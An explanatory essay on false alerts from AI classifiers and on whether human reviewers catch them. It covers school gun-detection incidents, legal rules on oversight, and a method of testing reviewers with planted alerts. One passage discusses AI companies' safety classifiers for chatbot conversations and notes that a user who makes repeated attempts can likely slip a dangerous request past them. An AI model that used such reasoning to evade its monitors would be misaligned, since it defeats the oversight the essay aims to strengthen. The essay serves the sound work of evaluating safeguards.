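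According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. If that were a calibrated probability, nine out of ten alerts with that rating would be true. But fewer than 1% of all alerts required the police, so at most about one alert in 90 could have had a rating that high, unless many alerts showed real guns that posed no danger. It seems more likely that the rating was not the probability of a gun. A principal who saw "90%" beside a blurry picture would have had no way of knowing that.

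The pupils' lawyer, who calls the system a danger to children, says that it produces 12 false positives a day in the county. That would be about 4,400 a year, which fits the Inspector General's "thousands". The district has 9,500 cameras, so each would raise a false alert about once every two years. If every camera sent one image per second for ten hours a day, the program would judge 342 million images a day and wrongly flag about 12 of them. Omnilert could then truthfully advertise a specificity above 99.99999%.

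A few weeks after the Kenwood search, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved pupils while officers searched the building and found no weapon. If safety staff had validated this alert, human review failed in a more ordinary way than at Kenwood. If the alert reached police by another route, the district still hadn't closed the gap it had promised to fix.

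### A gun that the cameras did not see

False alerts like these come to light because somebody responds to them, whereas a missed gun is usually discovered only if somebody fires it. In January 2025, a 17-year-old killed a fellow pupil and himself in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert was running. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the program raised no alert because the gun was not visible to the cameras. The company says more precisely that he did not brandish it in view of a camera "running visual gun detection", and it has since recommended switching detection on for every eligible camera.

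When a gun never appears in front of a working camera, the school would reasonably count it as a miss, but a laboratory test would not count it as an error because the program never received an image of the gun. If a program recognises 95% of guns that are clearly visible in an image, but only 40% of the guns that people bring into a school appear in front of a working camera, its sensitivity for all guns brought into the school is 38%. A pupil who knows how the system works can lower this further by keeping a gun hidden until he uses it.

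Undark also reports that there is little or no evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in real schools. This is partly because shootings are rare. A district that has no shooting for ten years after buying the software might well have had none without it.

Baltimore City, whose schools are separate from the county's, uses scanners from another company, Evolv, to check what pupils bring into 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 14,000 people pass through the scanners each morning and roughly 30% set off an alert, nearly always because of something like a laptop or a drinks can. At that rate, staff face about 4,200 alerts each morning, or around 756,000 in a 180-day school year. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun the following year.

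A school official said that the scanners seemed to be a deterrent. They may be, but the count would be the same if pupils had never brought weapons in, or if the scanners had missed the ones they brought. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has alleged that Evolv's scanners missed weapons in several schools.

Evolv's scanners in the city raise about 350 times as many alerts each day as Omnilert does in the county, according to the lawyer's figure for Omnilert. The difference does not show that Omnilert is the better classifier, because Evolv searches for objects that pupils carry into the building, Omnilert searches for guns in plain view, and neither count includes missed weapons.

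### What developers mean when they say a system worked

After the Kenwood search, Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed". According to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, the district's superintendent agreed, because the program's job was to raise an alert for humans to check.

By this standard, a false alert can never count as a failure. The company's reason is that it considers missing a real gun the worst possible outcome, so it sends anything that might be one to human reviewers. Accuracy then depends on the reviewers, but the company's statement contains no figure for how often they are right. Its own monitoring team approved the image of the crisps, and the company still maintained afterwards that most people would see a gun in it. To judge the two stages of review, a school would need to know what share of false alerts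 each stage rejects and what share of real guns each wrongly dismisses.

### Why error rates for AI systems are hard to compare

Companies that develop AI models face the same problem on a larger scale when they use classifiers to look for dangerous requests in chatbot conversations or harmful actions by the models. The error rates they publish can be hard to interpret. For example, a hypothetical service might handle 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous. If its classifier flags 80 of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 10,000 false alerts a day along with the 80 correct ones.

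Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 10,000 false alerts a day and a PPV of 0.8%. If each alert took two minutes to review, as at Kenwood, the company would need about 42 people working eight-hour shifts to review them all. With fewer reviewers, it would have to raise the alert threshold, or act on some alerts without review or ignore them. The classifier's sensitivity would then be a poor measure of how many dangerous users the company stops.

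The 0.1% figure could also refer to messages instead of conversations. If a conversation contains 20 messages and the classifier's errors are independent, 0.1% of messages means about 2% of conversations, or nearly 200,000 false alerts a day. The number would probably be lower because errors tend to cluster in certain conversations, but a reader who doesn't know the unit could be wrong by a factor of up to 20.

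The choice of test cases can make an even larger difference. Suppose that 1% of harmless conversations, such as a nurse's questions about lethal doses, resemble dangerous ones, and that the classifier wrongly flags 10% of these and none of the others. A developer who tests it on ordinary conversations will report a false positive rate of 0.1%, while one who tests it only on the difficult ones will report 10%. If both keep their test sets private, an outsider will conclude that the first developer's classifier is a hundred times better, although the two are identical.

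Sensitivity is harder still to compare, because people who want to misuse a system can change their behaviour when it stops them, whereas patients don't try to evade a sepsis model. If a classifier flags 95% of the dangerous requests in a fixed test set, a user who makes 20 independent attempts, each as hard to detect as those in the test, has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. But the user will also almost certainly set off at least one alert. Whether that counts as catching the user depends on how quickly the company acts and whether it reviews single messages or whole accounts.

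To check the developer's figure, outside reviewers would have to look for misses among the unflagged conversations. Random sampling works much less well here than in the earlier example, because the invented service misses only 20 conversations among nearly 10 million. Reviewers would have to read 15,000 private conversations, nearly all of them harmless, for about a 3% chance that the sample contained even one miss. If they found none, they could say with 95% confidence only that there were no more than about 2,000 misses, so the sensitivity could be as low as 4%.

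## How to test whether human review is a safeguard

Lawmakers and regulators often rely on a person to stop a classifier's mistakes from doing harm. The European Union's AI Act, its data protection law, and American guidance on medical software all describe what that person should be able to do. But their main provisions on human review do not require anyone to prove that reviewers recognise wrong alerts.

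### What the rules ask for

The AI Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Developers must enable these people to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

An unexplained alert does not clearly break these rules. Correct interpretation might require giving the reviewer reasons for each alert, or only telling them that 14% of the alerts are true. Article 14 also doesn't specify how to show that oversight is effective. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard it would be to enforce the duty to enable awareness of automation bias. They also object that the Act puts this duty mainly on developers and so neglects other causes of the bias,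 such as the setting where people use the system.

The Act has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely, for example by face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, but national or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the main start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new date covers stand-alone systems in fields such as education, law enforcement and essential public services (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

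Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It usually doesn't cover an alert that goes to a reviewer, because a person makes the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) discusses guidance from European regulators that a token review does not avoid the restriction. An organisation should therefore not rely on someone who approves every alert without looking, but it does not have to measure how many errors an attentive reviewer misses.

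Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that if a clinician reviews the output, the decision may no longer count as purely automated, and the patient may lose a legal claim to an explanation. If the clinician simply agrees with the computer, the review can leave the patient with less protection than she would have had without it.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which programs are not regulated as medical devices. Among other conditions, the program must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the program. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because it doesn't reveal which facts most influenced the suggestion.

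A sepsis alarm also counts as a device, even if it displays its reasons, because the FDA thinks clinicians facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is "time critical". In one of the FDA's examples, the agency oversees software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but not similar software that predicts long-term risk.

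The FDA therefore does not rely on clinicians to check the most urgent alerts, which is more realistic than assuming that a warning about automation bias will be enough. But its guidance is not binding, and it mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases". Such a test would check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but they could fully understand the reasons for a false alert and still follow it.

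### The dispute over clinicians as a safeguard

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. None required an agency to test whether its staff could oversee an algorithm before using it. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Walter (2023) similarly concluded, in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, that organisations should use human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in that particular case.

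*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) argues that human review of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, because clinicians lack the time and power to question the software's output. The paper calls for legal liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy these tools.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the alert, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. She therefore has good reason to follow an alert she doesn't believe, so her agreement would be weak evidence of the alert's quality.

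Human review sometimes catches errors, so it is not only symbolic. Call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow miscalculated risk scores than correct ones, and safety staff in Baltimore County cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes. But clinicians in experiments often followed wrong suggestions, so a hospital cannot tell from the general literature whether its own reviewers would catch errors.

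A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* is more optimistic about review. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises the commentary's argument that clinicians' judgement can protect patients if clinicians have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The commentary shares the critics' view that merely involving a clinician is not enough.

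These conditions are useful because an organisation can check them. For instance, it can ask reviewers what share of alerts are true, or find out whether the software lets them lower a risk level as well as raise it. But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The volunteers who checked face recognition matches had no time limit and could reject any match, yet they accepted many of the most convincing false ones. More knowledge of the software might not have helped, because the faces in those matches looked alike.

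### Planting wrong alerts among real ones

Airports test screeners by showing them images of fictional weapons. An organisation can test its review of alerts in a similar way, but it has to plant wrong alerts, which are harmless cases shown to reviewers with the usual warning. The results below show why it should also plant true alerts.

1. Collect past alerts that later investigation proved true or false, and keep the usual mix of easy and difficult cases.
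2. Change names, dates and other details so that reviewers don't recognise the cases.
3. Add the cases to the normal queue at random, across all reviewers and shifts.
4. Intercept each decision before anyone acts on it.
5. Count the share of true alerts and the share of false alerts that reviewers confirm.

If ten reviewers receive 200 planted false alerts and dismiss 140, the dismissal rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 76%. With only 50 planted alerts and the same rate, the interval would be 56% to 81%, which is much less useful.

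A team that dismissed 70% of all alerts at random would get the same 70% result, so the organisation also needs planted true alerts. If the reviewers confirm 180 out of 200, or 90% (85% to 93%), they can clearly tell many of the true alerts from the false ones. If they confirm only 60, the review is worthless, because they confirm true alerts at the same 30% rate as false ones.

The average can also hide large differences. In each row of the table, reviewers dismiss 140 of the 200 false alerts in total.

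| Comparison | Dismissed in the first group | Dismissed in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet shifts and busy shifts | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Easy cases and difficult cases | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Five of the reviewers and the other five | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The difference between shifts in the first row is 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 7 to 32. The organisation assigned the planted alerts to shifts at random, so the difference is not due to busy shifts getting harder cases. More staff on those shifts might help. An organisation that planted only easy cases would report the 95% in the second row.

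In the third row, the outcome of a false alert depends mostly on which reviewer opens it. If the ten reviewers are a sample from a much larger staff, the interval of 63% to 76% is also too narrow for the whole staff. Treating each reviewer's rate as a single observation widens it to about 51% to 89%. The organisation would have to test more reviewers to narrow that range, because planting more alerts with the same ten would hardly change it.

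To test whether reviewers find risks that the classifier misses, the organisation can also plant risky cases without an alert, as airports do. This test makes sense only if reviewers are supposed to look at cases without alerts.

### What result would count as failure

An organisation should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results, since almost any number can look acceptable afterwards. At a minimum, reviewers should confirm a clearly larger share of true alerts than of false ones.

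A stricter standard is that reviewers should do better than a higher alert threshold, which needs no reviewers. For the example classifier, assuming the bell-shaped scores used earlier, a threshold high enough to remove 70% of the false alerts would keep about 78% of the true ones. Reviewers who dismiss 70% of false alerts therefore fail if they confirm fewer than 78% of true ones. The reviewers in this test confirmed 90%, so they pass. They would still pass if the true values were at the worse end of both intervals. In that case they would confirm 85% of true alerts, while a threshold that removed as many false alerts would keep 82%.

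An organisation may also have told the public that reviewers stop a certain share of false alerts. If it promised at least 80%, the reviewers have failed, because the whole interval of 63% to 76% is below 80%. If it promised 60%, they have passed. If it promised 75%, the result is inconclusive, and the organisation would need about 300 planted false alerts to show that a rate of 70% falls short.

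Reviewers can pass all these tests and still do more harm than good. As in the earlier example, acting on every alert is better than relying on their review once the benefit of helping a risky case is more than about 43 times the harm of a needless action. At the worse end of both intervals, that threshold falls to about 26 times.

### Finding out why reviewers confirm false alerts

The reviewers confirmed 60 of the planted false alerts, but the count doesn't show why. The organisation can find out by having them record a judgement of each case before they see whether there was an alert. Suppose they first judge 170 of the 200 cases harmless, then change their minds about 30 of these when the alert appears. The other 30 confirmations would be cases they had judged risky from the start.

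In that case, 30 of the 60 errors arose after the alert appeared, and the reviewers made the other 30 without it. Redesigning the screen might prevent some of the first 30. Preventing the other 30 would require better evidence, such as a phone call to the family or an examination of the patient. Some reviewers would have changed their minds even without the alert, so the organisation should also ask reviewers to reconsider some cases without showing them anything new.

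Reviewers who know that they see only flagged cases will guess, before recording a first judgement, that each case had an alert. The organisation can prevent this by mixing in cases without alerts, although this adds to the work. Recording a first judgement may also make reviewers more careful than usual, so the organisation should run part of the test without that step to measure how they normally behave.

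### Tests that use real alerts

An organisation that can't plant alerts can investigate a random sample of the real alerts that reviewers dismissed. In the running example, the reviewer dismisses 3,545 alerts, 80 of them true. If the organisation investigates a random 500 of the dismissed alerts and finds 11 true ones, she probably dismissed between about 39 and 140 true alerts. Since she also confirmed 720 true alerts, she probably confirmed between 84% and 95% of all the true alerts. This test measures performance on real cases, but it requires 500 extra investigations.

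Another method is to have a second reviewer judge a sample of the cases without knowing which ones raised an alert. If the first reviewer confirms 38% of the alerts and the second judges only 25% of the same cases risky, the alert may have influenced the first reviewer, or she may have had better information. The comparison is fair only if both can make the same phone calls or examine the same patient. Even then, it shows how much the alert influences reviewers, not which reviewer was right.

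Logs of review time are easy to collect and to misread. A reviewer who approves a 40-page file in five seconds has not read it, but a short review can be good, as it was in Baltimore County. Changes in review time with workload are more informative. If reviewers spend half as long on each alert when the queue doubles, and they also confirm more false alerts, the organisation has good evidence that reviewers need more time.

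### The cost and ethics of planted alerts

Reviewing the 400 planted alerts would take about 13 hours at two minutes each, or 200 hours if each required half an hour with a medical record. Reviewers can't work on real alerts during that time, so an organisation with a long queue should give them extra time for the test. Otherwise, the test could delay help for someone in danger.

The test also needs a way to stop people from acting on planted alerts. The reviewers in the example confirm 240 of them, and each could bring police to a school or a caseworker to a family. Dismissed alerts can be dangerous too, as they were at Kenwood High School. If people acted on 1% of the dismissed planted alerts, the test would cause one or two needless actions. Planting a gun alert in a live system that also messages principals and police officers would be reckless.

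In a hospital, making a test more realistic can put patients at risk. A nurse can't examine an invented patient, so a planted record tests only how well she reads records. Attaching a false sepsis alert to a real patient would test her full response, but the patient might receive a needless blood test or antibiotics. A simulation with an actor is safer, but the nurse would know it was a test. Researchers can also study accidental errors, such as the miscalculated scores in Allegheny County, without creating new ones.

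Planted alerts can also change how much reviewers trust the classifier. If a system raises 100 real alerts a year and 90 are true, planting 200 true and 200 false alerts cuts the share that are true from 90% to 58%. Reviewers might reasonably become more suspicious, and the organisation would no longer be measuring their normal behaviour. If a system raises 5,750 real alerts a year and 13.9% are true, the same planted alerts would raise that share only to 16.3%, which few people would notice.

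It seems fair to tell staff that some alerts are planted without saying which. They may then check more carefully than usual, so the results could be somewhat better than in normal work. The organisation should avoid punishing individuals for their results, because a reviewer who fears for her job may protect herself by confirming every doubtful alert, planted or not.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

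**Reducing false alerts** is a good place to start, because people respond more readily to alerts that are usually right, as Hügli and colleagues found in their airport study. Raising the threshold does this and also leaves more time for each alert. However, it increases the number of missed cases, and it may not make reviewers better at recognising the remaining false alerts, which tend to be the difficult ones.

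**A second reviewer** can help if the two people make different mistakes. In the running example, suppose a second person with the same skill reviews every alert, and the organisation acts only if both confirm it. If their errors are independent, false alerts acted on fall from 1,485 to about 446, but true alerts acted on also fall, from 720 to 648. If they always make the same mistakes, the second review adds cost without changing either number.

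Real reviewers are likely to be somewhere in between. Suppose again that two of three false face matches would each fool 15% of people, and the third would fool 57%. Two reviewers working separately would both accept about 12% of such matches. Multiplying the average of 29% by itself gives only 8%, because it ignores that the third match is hard for everyone. The AI Act's check by two people would therefore remove fewer errors than this simple calculation suggests.

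Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* describes how the British breast screening service has two readers work in isolation, so that neither can follow the other, and sends their disagreements to arbitration. Arbitration should lose fewer true alerts than requiring both readers to agree.

**Judging first** means that reviewers record an opinion before seeing the alert, then record whether the alert changed it. Health Education England favours this for clinicians, based mostly on interviews, but warns that people who see the AI's output late may wrongly reject it. The experimental evidence is not very encouraging. Students in the X-ray experiment by Rainey and colleagues judged each image before they learned the AI's decision, and still seemed to do worse when the AI was wrong. In another experiment,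 people who had to think first also rejected more of the AI's right answers.

**Training** doesn't prevent automation bias, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, although many policies rely on it. It may still help people respond better to alerts. A nurse who knows that 4% of alerts are followed by sepsis within eight hours can decide better than one who has to guess, and a principal who knows what cancelled alerts look like is less likely to call the police about one.

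The case for **rotation**, or moving reviewers to other work after a fixed time, rests mainly on the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. The half-hour limit on sustained attention in those studies may not apply to people who read files. An organisation could test this by comparing how often reviewers dismiss the planted alerts in the first and last hours of a shift. Rotation would not help with false alerts that even rested reviewers mistake for real ones.

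### When reviewers lose the skill to check

A reviewer who passes the test this year may not pass it in five years. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that classifies cells in bone marrow samples. Hospitals want it partly because they have too few specialists. But if it takes over the routine samples, pathologists will get less practice examining normal and abnormal cells, and may lose the skill they need to recognise its mistakes. Bainbridge raised the same worry about factory operators in 1983. Gitau's paper is a philosophical essay, so it gives a plausible reason to expect this loss but doesn't measure it.

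Ordinary records would probably not reveal that reviewers are becoming less able to judge cases themselves. They may agree with the classifier more often, which a manager could take as a sign that the classifier has improved. Average accuracy might even rise if the classifier is more accurate than the reviewers. The damage would appear when the classifier fails, for example after a software fault or a change in the patient population.

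An organisation can detect this loss by giving reviewers a set of cases without alerts before it introduces the classifier, and a new set of equal difficulty each year afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the organisation needs about 290 judgements each time. A team of ten could provide these by judging 29 cases each, but the result would measure the team's accuracy, not any one person's. Comparing the results with those of a similar team that doesn't use the classifier would show whether the classifier caused the fall.

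Regular practice without alerts might also preserve reviewers' skill, especially if they later learn whether they were right. Past cases are safer for this than live ones because nobody has to withhold a warning that could help a patient. Experienced pathologists may slowly forget how to judge a sample alone, but new staff need the practice most because those who have worked only with the software may never have learned how.
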